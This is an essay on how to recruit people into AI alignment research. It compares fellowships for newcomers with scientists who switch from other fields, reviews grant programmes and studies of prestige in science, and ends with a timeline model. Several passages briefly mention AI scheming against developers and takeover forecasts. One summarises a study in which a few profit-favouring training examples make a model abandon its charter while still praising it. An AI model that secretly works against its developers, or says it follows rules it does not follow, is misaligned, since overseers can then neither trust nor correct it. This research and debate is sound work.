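The organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. They also thought that the programme had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk, and that some of these had changed their research direction or career. PIBBSS reported several problems. Fellows wrote too little down. Some had divided loyalties because their home departments reward journal papers, and the organisers suspect that fellows held back ideas they could have posted on a forum within weeks. Many lacked the machine-learning background to apply their knowledge to present-day AI systems. The pivot penalty would lead us to expect this last problem, and the organisers did not have enough time to fix it with teaching.

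Fellows with little research experience struggled more than the others, and PIBBSS became less willing to admit them. The 18 fellows in 2023 had on average about three years more research experience than those of the year before. Nora and Dusan write in *Retrospective* that they were considerably more excited about the research than in the first year and that more fellows made a lasting commitment to the field. One fellow, an assistant professor of law, moved into work on AI risk and developed a proposal to make AI developers strictly liable for the harm they cause, with punitive damages to account for disasters too large to insure. The proposal required a good knowledge of tort law but no machine learning.

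The 2024 group was even more senior and produced more work that was nearly ready to publish. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, extended results in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some alignment researchers use to study how a network changes in training. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, worked on sparse autoencoders, a method that fellows at MATS, a programme for newcomers, had helped to develop. Clarke found that the parts these autoencoders extract from a model tend to appear together in patterns, which challenges the assumption that they are independent.

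PIBBSS credits the improvement to seniority, but other things changed as well. In 2023 the organisers introduced progress reports, a closing symposium and six weeks together in one office. In 2024 the programme ran for its whole three months in a London building full of safety researchers and had a full-time director. More fellows also worked on current AI systems, where finishing a paper is easier. The organisers wanted to restore some balance between research directions in 2025, because variety is usually the programme's strength. Admitting people with a research record may lead to both more finished papers and fewer unusual directions.

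The mentors' reports are the most useful evidence for comparing converts with beginners. In 2022, six of the ten mentors who answered a survey said the fellowship had been a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two more said it was as good. In 2024, most mentors rated it above their typical work. One mentor in 2023 received pages of mathematics and philosophy from a fellow each week "with very little effort from me", and several fellows that year worked without a mentor at all, which the organisers thought went well. The surveys are tiny, and the mentors are volunteers describing their own choices. Still, entrants who need little supervision are useful to a field that is short of supervisors.

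### Five people and no new agendas

The company Conjecture ran Refine from August to October 2022. Its founder thought mentorship was part of the problem, because a beginner who learns from one alignment researcher also learns that researcher's view of the alignment problem and then finds it hard to see another. MATS was the main example of this kind of mentorship. Refine replaced specialist mentors with one generalist, who would question everybody's ideas without steering them towards an existing agenda. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on the nature of the alignment problem, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting criticism and writing up the results.

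The programme aimed to produce researchers "with their own radically different agendas", and its founder scored it 0 out of 5 on that goal. Of the five participants, two were pursuing research bets that did not differ radically from established approaches, one was still building an approach, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

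Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* gives several reasons. The programme advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat groups, so its applicants were much alike and it had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Two of the five participants had already worked closely with the field. The programme should have tested applicants harder for the ability to generate their own ideas, admit mistakes and bear the strain of working alone, since every participant was weak on at least one of the traits the founder now thinks necessary. It also spent too long on two of the founder's favourite topics and too little time surveying existing work and challenging people's models of the problem.

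Lastly, the founder came to doubt Refine's aim, thinking that creating new researchers leaves the hard question of what solving alignment requires to somebody else. That might be reasonable if there were decades to solve the problem. The founder had a plan for working on the question directly, and so stopped running Refine.

The score could hardly be lower, but it is weaker evidence about the method than it seems. If one participant in 50 can be expected to found a new agenda, a group of five will produce none 90% of the time. Even at one in five, it would produce none a third of the time. The verdict also came within weeks of the programme's end. Participants had put about 25 posts on the main alignment forum, all five would highly recommend the programme, and several established researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply.

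Jesse Hoogland is a counterexample to Refine's theory about mentors. He joined MATS, the programme Refine criticised, a few months later under Evan Hubinger. He became interested in how models develop during training and helped to organise the conferences that led to developmental interpretability, now an agenda with its own organisation, Timaeus. His case shows that mentors don't always narrow a student's thinking, but one case can't show what they usually do, and MATS reports that 52% of the presentations in its winter 2023–24 round were on interpretability.

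Nobody has properly tested Refine's original idea, because the programme never reached the people it was designed for. AFFINE's 2026 seminar is the closest thing to a second attempt.

### Grants for people who had never worked on alignment

In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Laboratories, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI wanted to attract people new to the field. It disbanded the team behind the grants the following May, which suggests how quickly a company's priorities can change. The announcement is evidence that a leading company wanted newcomers, but it came before the recipients were chosen, so it is not evidence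 of what the money achieved.

The UK AISI's Alignment Project is larger and better documented. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* invited researchers who "may have never considered this topic before", and more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced 60 winners from a shortlist of 101 and total funding of £27 million, or about £450,000 a project.

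Several winners are the kind of people that advocates of converts have in mind. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are eminent economists who study how to write rules that lead self-interested parties to behave well. They will ask how such rules could govern AI systems, including ones whose designers can make them forget things, which economists can't do with people. Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, and her colleague Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, so that developers could better predict what kind of model they will get. Two more economists, Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, won a grant to study trust between people and AI (TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026)). Four Canadian projects draw on game theory, statistics and physics. Their funding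 is $165,000 for one year, according to Brooks's *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (2026).

All these people are applying methods they already know to problems that suit them, an approach the evidence on pivots supports. UK AISI also offers each project an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with, which provides some of the alignment knowledge that scientists from other fields lack.

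Other winners, including Bengio's LawZero and the British safety organisation Arcadia Impact, were already in the field. In September 2026, Arcadia's researchers published one of the first substantial results, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined a popular proposal for giving models good motives, in which developers train a model on a large body of documents describing how it should behave before it learns to answer questions. They hope this will guide it in situations that later training never covers.

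The researchers invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. In one version, the model read 190 million tokens (fragments of words) of documents describing dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. It then practised on 8,192 examples where obeying the charter and making the most profit led to the same choice. When the two later led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before. In another test, the practice examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Reading the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one.

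Baines and colleagues conclude that the public evidence does not show that the method can solve the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI, though they allow that companies may do it better in private. This is useful, checkable work of the kind that people already in the field can do soonest.

The economists have been about as quick. Bergemann and Morris, with Andrew Koh, posted "Mechanism design for alignment and control" in the same month, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) already cites it. The Australian government, which also backs the Alignment Project, supported the second paper. Theorists need no laboratory, so they can publish within seven months of a grant, which is probably too soon for a physicist testing a training method at scale.

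The government had planned a second round for summer 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme that year as unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. An economist with a chair at Yale will stay in the field only while the work is interesting or pays, and a single round gives little time to find out which of the two keeps them there.

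### Papers from outside the programmes

These programmes account for a small part of what researchers publish on safety. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to mid-2026, of which 2,328 were on safety. About 600 of those safety papers show a link to a dedicated safety organisation, a training programme or a funder. MATS led the most papers, with 48, ahead of the Montreal institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, more than any other organisation, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51.

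Leading that list is an achievement for a training programme, but 48 papers are only about 2% of the total. Work outside the dedicated organisations has also grown faster than work linked to them. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had such a link, compared with about 150 of 954 in 2026, so papers without one accounted for about 85% of the increase.

The conference figures understate the programmes' share. The search misses perhaps a tenth of affiliations. MATS claims more than 200 papers in all, so most of its output appears outside the main sessions of these conferences. A fellow who later joins a company publishes under the company's name. Some topics that safety organisations care about also hardly appear at the conferences. Only nine of the 2,328 papers concern control, which means staying safe even if a model is working against its developers, and 34 concern scheming and deception.

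The subjects also differ. There are 657 papers on interpretability and 584 on making models resist attacks or finding ways to attack them, where mainstream researchers can use familiar methods and get clear results. Only 27 are on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems and one of the most unsettled parts of alignment. So mainstream researchers have contributed far more papers to the field than the programmes have, mostly on questions that already had standards of evidence.

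The dataset records organisations but not careers, so it can't show how many of the people who wrote the other 800 papers from 2026 came to alignment from another field. Many probably did, since a machine-learning professor doesn't need a fellowship to add a safety project. But each paper may also have a doctoral student as first author who has never worked on anything else.

### Which comparisons the data allow

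| Programme | Whom it admitted | Main reported result | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Mostly beginners, about a fifth with doctorates | About 80% of pre-2025 alumni in AI safety | MATS, from alumni's jobs |
| PIBBSS 2022 | 20 people from other sciences | 6–10 made interesting progress | Organisers |
| PIBBSS 2024 | A more senior group | 6 of 8 mentors rated the outcome 7 out of 10 or higher | Mentors |
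| Refine | Five people, most familiar with alignment | No radically new agenda | Founder |
| Alignment Project | Academics and safety organisations | First papers after seven months | Nobody yet |

Each of these programmes reports a different outcome, so the table can't be used to rank them. MATS would probably also score close to zero by Refine's standard, at least per fellow, and Refine would do well by MATS's standard, since nearly all its participants were still working on alignment when it ended. The data do allow comparisons within one programme over time, and the best of these is from PIBBSS, where more experienced fellows finished more work, though support also improved each year.

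Researchers could use Clay's dataset to compare the shares of people who stay in the field after MATS and after PIBBSS, with the same definition for both. But it has only 31 PIBBSS profiles. If about 80% stay after each programme, chance alone could produce a gap of 15 percentage points, so only a very large difference would be detectable.

Funders would learn more from following rejected applicants. In summer 2026, about 600 of MATS's 2,200 applicants reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. MATS (2026) finds that applications predict mentors' later ratings only weakly, so many of the roughly 480 rejected finalists must closely resemble those who received offers. UK AISI also assessed 41 full proposals that it did not fund. Most of those applicants presumably have public records, so anyone could check in 2028 whether they are working on alignment without the grant.

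Following them would show what each programme adds. To compare newcomers with converts, the same judges would also have to read work from both groups without knowing who wrote it. Anthropic is in the best position to do this, because its fellows and residents will share mentors, models and research questions. Its judges would still have to agree on what good alignment research looks like.

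## Does recruiting by prestige narrow a field?

A programme with more applicants than places needs some way to judge who is good, and the easiest is to go by reputation. In alignment, some candidates have earned their reputation inside the field, by training under a known mentor or getting a reference from someone at a safety organisation. Others earned it in another field, like the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who won grants from the UK AI Security Institute.

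The two kinds of prestige could have opposite effects on a field. Insiders tend to vouch for people whose work makes sense to them, so recruiting on their word should favour ideas the field already has. A physics prize is no evidence of the winner's views on alignment, so recruiting by such prizes can bring in ideas that insiders would not have picked. Recruiting this way can also give one person's ideas more followers than those ideas deserve.

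### Attention in a large field

Prestige matters more when researchers don't have time to read everything. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. As a subject grew, its researchers increasingly cited the same few papers. When electrical engineers published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations and the least-cited half received 43.7%. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7% and the bottom half just over 20%.

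The list of leading papers also changes less from year to year as a subject grows. Chu and Evans ranked each subject's 50 most-cited papers every year and found that the correlation between one year's ranking and the next is about 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In a small subject, a paper that reaches the top 0.1% typically takes nine years to do so, as readers find it through one another's references. In the largest subjects, such papers get there in under a year, which leaves little room for an obscure paper to gain readers slowly.

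Chu and Evans suggest two reasons why scholars cite the canon more as their field grows. Overloaded readers and reviewers understand a new paper by relating it to famous ones, so authors present their work as an addition to the canon. And when many new ideas arrive together, they compete for attention and none reaches the whole field. Veteran scholars showed this pattern too.

On this evidence, growth narrows attention whoever the recruits are, and 2,000 newcomers would crowd the literature more than fifty famous converts. Safety research is still a small field, with 954 papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026, so its canon should still be fairly open. Causation may also run the other way. Chu and Evans accept in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* that small new fields may try several directions until they settle on a fruitful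 canon, which then lets them grow. In that case, settling does harm only if the field settles on the wrong canon.

### Ideas from famous universities

Hiring spreads ideas between departments, mostly from more prestigious ones to less prestigious ones. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) covers 5,032 computer science professors at the 205 American and Canadian departments that award doctorates. Eighteen of those departments had trained half of the professors.

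For five topics, including quantum computing and deep learning, Morgan and colleagues checked whether each department took up the topic by hiring someone who already worked on it. Hiring explained 88 of the 241 times a department took up a topic, and in 81% of those the topic moved from a more prestigious university to a less prestigious one. Hiring in general would lead us to expect about that share, because only 12% of the professors worked at a more prestigious department than the one that trained them.

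They then simulated how an idea spreads from one department, with a fixed chance of passing along each hiring link. Ideas with a high chance of passing along reached most departments wherever they started, while those with a lower chance went much further if they started at a prestigious department.

In the fitted formula, how far an idea spreads depends on *p* ÷ −log(1 − *d*), where *p* is the idea's chance of being passed along a link and *d* is the department's place in the ranking, 0.1 for the top tenth and 0.5 for the fifth tenth. The divisor is 0.105 for the top tenth and 0.693 for the fifth. An idea from the middle of the ranking needs 6.6 times the chance of being passed on to spread as far as one from the top tenth, for example 66% instead of 10%.

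The simulation assumes that prestigious departments have no better ideas than others, which may be false. It also measures an idea's quality only by how easily the idea spreads, so it can't show that prestige helps false ideas. Real topics don't always depend on hiring to spread. Departments adopted deep learning through new professors about as often as chance would predict (35% of cases, against an expected 34%), probably because so many existing professors took it up.

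University safety research has probably spread more like deep learning, since most recent papers have no detectable link to a safety organisation. Hiring from a few elite places should matter more for a small specialty such as agent foundations, which few professors will take up on their own.

### What a prize does to its surroundings

Prizes offer a cleaner test because they raise one person's standing on a known date. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart studied life scientists appointed as investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a major honour for mid-career researchers in the United States. They found earlier papers by other people on the same subjects as the winners' papers, and compared each with a paper on an unrelated subject from the same journal issue.

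After the announcement, papers neighbouring the winners' work received about 7% fewer citations a year than the comparison papers, and the gap kept widening. The most recent papers lost the most citations, and those at least seven years old lost none. Papers by the winners' earlier collaborators also lost none.

The winners did not simply absorb the lost attention. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) found that the same honour gave the winners' own earlier papers only a small, brief boost. Reschke and colleagues think other scientists moved away from the winners' subjects, because citations from papers on the same narrow subject fell more than two and a half times as much as citations from elsewhere, and the papers that still cited the neighbours were on less similar subjects than before. This is a milder form of the deterrence that seems to lift when a star scientist dies.

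The result reversed in the least established subjects, roughly the bottom 20 to 30%, where papers had few citations or appeared in minor journals. In these subjects, a prize brought the neighbours more citations. Reschke and colleagues reason that people doubt whether such a subject is worth working on, and that a prize for one of its members reassures them. Alignment was in that position for years. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics wrote it off as "very fringe" until quite recently.

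Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, linked 405 prizes from across science, awarded between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same pace for the ten years before the prize. Ten years after the prize, the winners' topics were ahead of the matched topics on every measure of growth.

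| Measure, ten years after the prize | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|
| Papers published | 40% |
| Citations | 33% |
| Incumbents still publishing on the topic | 55% |
| Researchers new to the topic | 37% |
| Star scientists, the most-cited 5% of the discipline | 47% |

About 46% of the entrants were newcomers, whose first paper was on the prizewinning topic, so prizes attracted beginners as well as stars. Extra money doesn't explain their arrival, at least in the life sciences. Among 2,853 topics with grants from the National Institutes of Health, funding stayed level after the prize.

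About 40% of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches. Growth was strongest after prizes for recent work and prizes specific to one discipline. Prize committees may also recognize topics that are about to take off, and matching on past growth can't rule that out, so Jin and colleagues present the link between prizes and growth as a correlation.

The finding on variety is weaker than the finding on growth. Jin and colleagues measured how many different topics the entrants had worked on before, and found more variety where the prizewinning topic had grown more. They give the example of an 11.6% gain in variety for a topic about four and a half times the size of its matched topics. The typical prizewinning topic was only about 1.4 times the size of its matched topics, so its gain was probably small. Even entrants from varied backgrounds may all end up working on the winner's question.

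Jin and colleagues did not measure whether other topics shrank as a result of the growth. Suppose two topics have 100 researchers each, and ten people move from the first to the second. The second topic is now 22% larger than the first, but the total number of researchers hasn't changed. More than half of the entrants had published on something else first, so some of the growth probably did come from other topics. The loss could be worse in a small field, where a few departures can end an agenda that only four people pursue.

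The results fit together if a prize draws people into a broad topic while they keep some distance from the winner's exact subject. Both studies are closer to a prize for alignment research than to recruiting a laureate from another field into alignment. The nearest case to such recruitment is IBM's entry into personal computers in 1981, which Reschke and colleagues mention. It drew in many software firms and the market grew, and most of those firms ended up writing software for IBM's design.

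### The charge of insularity

Critics of alignment mostly object to prestige earned inside the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who publish on their own forums, take money from the same few donors, and often live with or date one another. To join the Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into AI work since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder.

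Transformer's main example is the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network from its internal parts. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm "misguided" and blames the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers who study language processing complain that the new recruits rediscover existing methods. A small, overlapping group also writes most of the papers on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers. Critics fear that this group will read too much into ambiguous behaviour, as researchers did fifty years ago when they tried to teach apes language.

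Insiders' tastes can't fully explain why interpretability is so common, because it also makes up more than a quarter of the safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences, and most of those papers come from outside the field's organisations. But the share was higher at MATS, at about half of the presentations in one round, and MATS decided to reduce interpretability's dominance in later rounds.

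In late 2025, Google DeepMind said it was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. If many others now leave for whatever DeepMind takes up next, Hendrycks's explanation will look stronger.

Defenders of the close network say it is faster. Alex Altair, who recently chose people for a small research team, told Transformer that he can simply message someone he knows, whereas a stranger from the internet needs vetting. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere, so waiting for a conference to review a paper takes too long. The time saved matters in a field where senior people have little to spare, but strangers find it harder to get in. In 23 interviews in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders told MATS that organisations now hire so selectively that promising people can't get in.

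### What selection at MATS rewarded

MATS's analysis of its own admissions gives an unusually detailed view of how much insiders' opinions count. For summer 2026, MATS replaced separate reviews by each mentor with a central first review, in which a language model scored applications against fixed criteria. Mentors then ranked the people who passed. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 804 applicants reached the mentors, including some who bypassed the central score, and 189 of them were ranked by at least one mentor.

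The next table shows how often mentors ranked different kinds of applicant. Its figures come from MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* and *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (all 2026).

| Applicants | Ranked | Comparison group | Ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee at an AI safety organisation | 19.6% | No such referee | 7.2% |
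| Had applied to MATS before | 15.2% | First application | 6.2% |
| Top fifth for agreement with MATS on AI risks | 15.1% | Bottom fifth | 3.8% |
| Academic referee in AI or machine learning | 11.3% | No such referee | 7.1% |
| Academic referee in another science | 9.7% | No such referee | 8.3% |

Applicants to MATS with a reference from someone in the field had a much better chance of admission than those with a reference from a professor in another science, partly because they tended to have done relevant work already. Taking part in many safety programmes hardly helped by itself. MATS also asked applicants to rank AI risks and compared their answers with a reference ranking, to check that they wanted to work on safety for the right reasons. But someone with a sound but unusual view of the risks would also score badly.

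The clearest case of inside prestige is Neel Nanda, a well-known interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who runs his own training and selection process. Mentors ranked 13 of his 23 trainees in the pool (57%), including eight of the 14 who had failed the central score (MATS, *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 2026). Some of those rankings may have been Nanda's own, and it's unclear from them whether he sees ability that the score misses or prefers people he has already taught.

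In the previous round, fellows with an insider's reference got slightly higher ratings from their mentors, 7.65 out of 10 against 7.31. But the reference didn't help predict ratings once MATS took its reviewers' own scores into account (MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026)). The nine fellows with an academic referee from another science were rated highest, at 7.90, though nine is too few to conclude much.

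These comparisons include only admitted applicants. If applicants without a well-placed referee needed a stronger application to get in, the two groups would look alike afterwards even if the reference were informative. The ratings also come from mentors inside the field, so a fellow with a good idea that the mentor found irrelevant could score poorly.

Central review treated converts less generously in one respect. For experimental work, research skills made up half of the score, and reviewers multiplied that half by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant. A physicist with distant experience would therefore score 20% lower than a machine-learning researcher with directly relevant experience and the same marks on every criterion. The pivot penalty gives some support for such a discount, but a programme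 that applies it will admit fewer people from distant fields, who are the most likely to bring unfamiliar ideas.

It is too early to tell what else central review changed. Mentors' ratings did not visibly jump after an earlier, partial move towards it, and averaged between 7.2 and 7.5 in each of the four rounds before summer 2026. Men and women succeeded at broadly similar rates before and after the change (MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026)). Neither result shows whether the fellows' ideas became more or less varied.

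Mentors kept the final choice, which preserves some variety because a candidate whom one group would reject could still appeal to another. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) reports that interpretability mentors favoured mathematics and research skills, while oversight and control mentors favoured software engineering and the ability to work with others.

### Questions, judges and funders

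A recruit's background widens a field only if the recruit can use it to choose what to study. MATS fellows apply to particular mentors and work in those mentors' areas, so a biologist who joins an interpretability project brings new skills to an existing question. When the Rockefeller Foundation paid for Max Delbrück's move into biology, he chose the organism and the question. Applicants to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project also proposed their own work.

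Prestige earned outside a field helps keep it broad. A tenured economist can pursue a question that established alignment researchers dismiss, while a graduate who needs a reference in four months would be unwise to. But the people who follow a famous convert into the field may not be as independent. Yoshua Bengio's LawZero has added a distinct agenda to the field. If it grows to 100 staff, as its co-president thinks it could, it would be a sixth the size of the field's 2025 technical workforce, and most of its staff would presumably work on Bengio's approach.

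The people who judge the work can undo the effect of varied recruitment. Converts who need incumbents' approval for their next grant will drift towards questions the incumbents like. Judges from a convert's old field may not know whether the work is relevant. An economist, for example, can check a theorem about incentives without knowing whether it matters for AI. One answer is to have outsiders judge whether the work is sound, and several incumbents who disagree with one another judge whether it is relevant.

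How the funder combines the incumbents' opinions then matters a great deal. Suppose three of them give an unusual proposal 9, 3 and 2 out of 10, and a conventional one 6, 6 and 6. Averaging favours the conventional proposal by 6 to 4.7. A funder who also sets aside some money for any proposal that one judge rates 9 would support the unusual one as well. This wastes more money on bad ideas than averaging alone does, but gains more if the judges often miss good ones.

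At MATS, the choice of mentors probably matters more than the choice of fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only about 80. To help choose among the mentors, it collects opinions on their research directions from experts with a range of views within the field. An approach that none of those experts favours will get no fellows, however open the applications are.

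When a field has several funders, a proposal rejected by one can go to another. If an unusual proposal has a 20% chance with any one funder, it has a 67% chance of being funded by at least one of five, provided they decide independently. If all five ask the same advisers, the chance stays close to 20%. Alignment research has gained funders since 2025, including the British, Canadian and German governments. But the Alignment Project pools public and private money, so all its applicants went through a single selection.

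## How the time left and AI research tools change the choice

A newcomer takes longer to become useful than an established scientist who switches fields, but is probably more likely to stay. The better recruit therefore depends on how much longer human research can affect how AI turns out. Serious forecasts range from about one year to fourteen years. AI tools complicate the choice because they already do some of the work that funders hire both groups to do.

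### When scientists do their best work

The careers of great scientists give a rough idea of how long a newcomer needs to reach their peak. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, Jones and Weinberg (2011) used biographies to determine how old 525 Nobel laureates were when they did their prize-winning work.

| Average age at prize-winning work | Physics | Chemistry | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
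| Work done up to 1905 | 36.9 | 36.1 | 37.6 |
| Work done from 1985 | 50.3 | 46.3 | 45.0 |
| All laureates, 1900–2008 | 37.2 | 40.2 | 39.9 |

Recent physics laureates were the oldest of the three groups, despite the field's reputation as a young person's subject. The recent averages are rough because few laureates qualify. According to *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, winners wait about 17 years on average for the prize, so many scientists who did prize-worthy work after 1985 were probably still waiting in 2008.

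Physics became known as a young person's field while physicists were developing quantum mechanics. The share of Nobel laureates in physics who had done their prize-winning work by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923. The share who had done it by 40 peaked at 78% in 1934 and had fallen to 19% by 2000. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he produced his version of quantum mechanics. Two years earlier, he had nearly failed his doctoral exams because he knew so little about classical electromagnetism.

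Jones and Weinberg suggest that the old knowledge had lost some of its value, so beginners had less to learn. Leading physics papers of that time cited unusually recent work, and established physicists turned to newer sources too. Alignment also has little settled knowledge to master, which favours newcomers. But young alignment theorists have nothing like the decades of precise measurements that Heisenberg's generation could use to check a new theory.

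Theorists among the laureates did their best work 4.4 years earlier than experimenters, and each extra year before the final degree was associated with a delay of 0.3 years. On these figures, a laureate who finished a doctorate at 26 would do the prize-winning work about 14 years later, at 40, or about nine years later, at 35, if it was theory. Jones and Weinberg did not establish what causes these patterns, and training time can't be the whole explanation. *Creative Careers*, a study of Nobel laureates in economics, found that many important economists peaked well before 30.

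Most useful research is far below Nobel level, and some MATS fellows have done influential work within a year of starting. Still, a funder who expects the decisive years to come soon will mostly pay for newcomers' early work and miss their best.

### A simple model

Suppose the value of a recruit is

*p* × *q* × (*T* − *r*) − *m*

where *p* is the chance that the recruit stays in the field, *q* is yearly output after training, *r* is the number of years spent learning, *m* is the cost of mentors' time, and *T* is the number of years available. The unit is one year's work by a trained newcomer.

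| | Newcomer | Convert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying, *p* | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Yearly output, *q* | 1 | 2 |
| Years of learning, *r* | 2 | 0.5 |
| Mentors' time, *m* | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The 0.8 is based on MATS's report that about 80% of its earlier alumni work in AI safety or security. The other numbers in the table are assumptions.

With three years available, a newcomer is worth 0.8 × 1 × (3 − 2) − 0.3 = 0.5, and a convert is worth 0.3 × 2 × (3 − 0.5) − 0.1 = 1.4. With fifteen years, the newcomer is worth 10.1 and the convert 8.6. The convert starts sooner, but each further year adds 0.8 to the newcomer's value and only 0.6 to the convert's, so the newcomer catches up after 7.5 years. The pivot penalty suggests that the convert's expertise often won't carry over. In that case, *q* falls to 1 and the newcomer catches up after 3.3 years.

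Other plausible changes move the crossing point just as far.

| Change to the assumptions | When newcomers pull ahead |
|---|---|
| None | After 7.5 years |
| Convert's expertise does not carry over | After 3.3 years |
| Convert also needs two years to learn | After 3 years |
| One convert costs as much as two newcomers | After 3.4 years |
| Convert's chance of staying is 0.4 | Never |
| 30 of the 80 newcomers in every 100 who stay would have entered anyway | Never |

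The most important number is the share of converts who stay, which nobody has measured. If 30% stay, converts eventually fall behind newcomers, but if 40% stay, they never do. A funder who believes these numbers might gain more from persuading converts to stay, with a longer grant or a permanent post, than from choosing them better.

The last row slightly undervalues newcomers relative to converts, because some converts would also have come without help. But the model undervalues converts by omitting the work of people who leave, such as a resident who spends six months producing one good paper and then goes back to a university.

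### How many years are left

Paul Christiano forecasts one of the shortest timelines. Wells reports that in his Toronto lectures, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes that governments will slow development down. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

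The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects it by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). The AI researcher Ege Erdil, who debated Kokotajlo in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, thirteen or fourteen years away.

With the model's original numbers, converts are the better choice if Christiano's three years or Patel's date is right, and newcomers are better if Erdil's is. If only one year were left, a newcomer would still be in training at the end of it and would have used mentors' time without contributing anything, while a convert would be worth 0.2.

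These forecasts are about different events. Christiano was describing a risk, and even odds also mean a 50% chance that the field has more than three years. Erdil was predicting when all work will be automated, and AI could take over alignment research well before that. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put researchers out of work, though their jobs will change radically. If so, *T* has no sharp end, which helps newcomers.

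Recent evidence has pushed forecasters in both directions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. The researcher Tom Davidson moved strongly towards shorter timelines after reading METR's report (Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026)), but still thinks a shortage of computing power could slow progress later.

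Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI agents do much worse on work inside AI companies than forecast. An extrapolation from METR's benchmark suggested that by September the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's own research (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Some of the tasks that researchers give agents may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look less reliable than they are, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even so, agents that often fail can speed up a company's research a good deal if their failures are easy to spot.

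A funder can weigh several forecasts by their probability. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Suppose the time left is either three years or fifteen. With a 20% chance of three years, a newcomer is worth 8.2 on average and a convert 7.2. If the two are equally likely, the newcomer is still worth more, 5.3 to 5.0, because fifteen years allows many more years of work.

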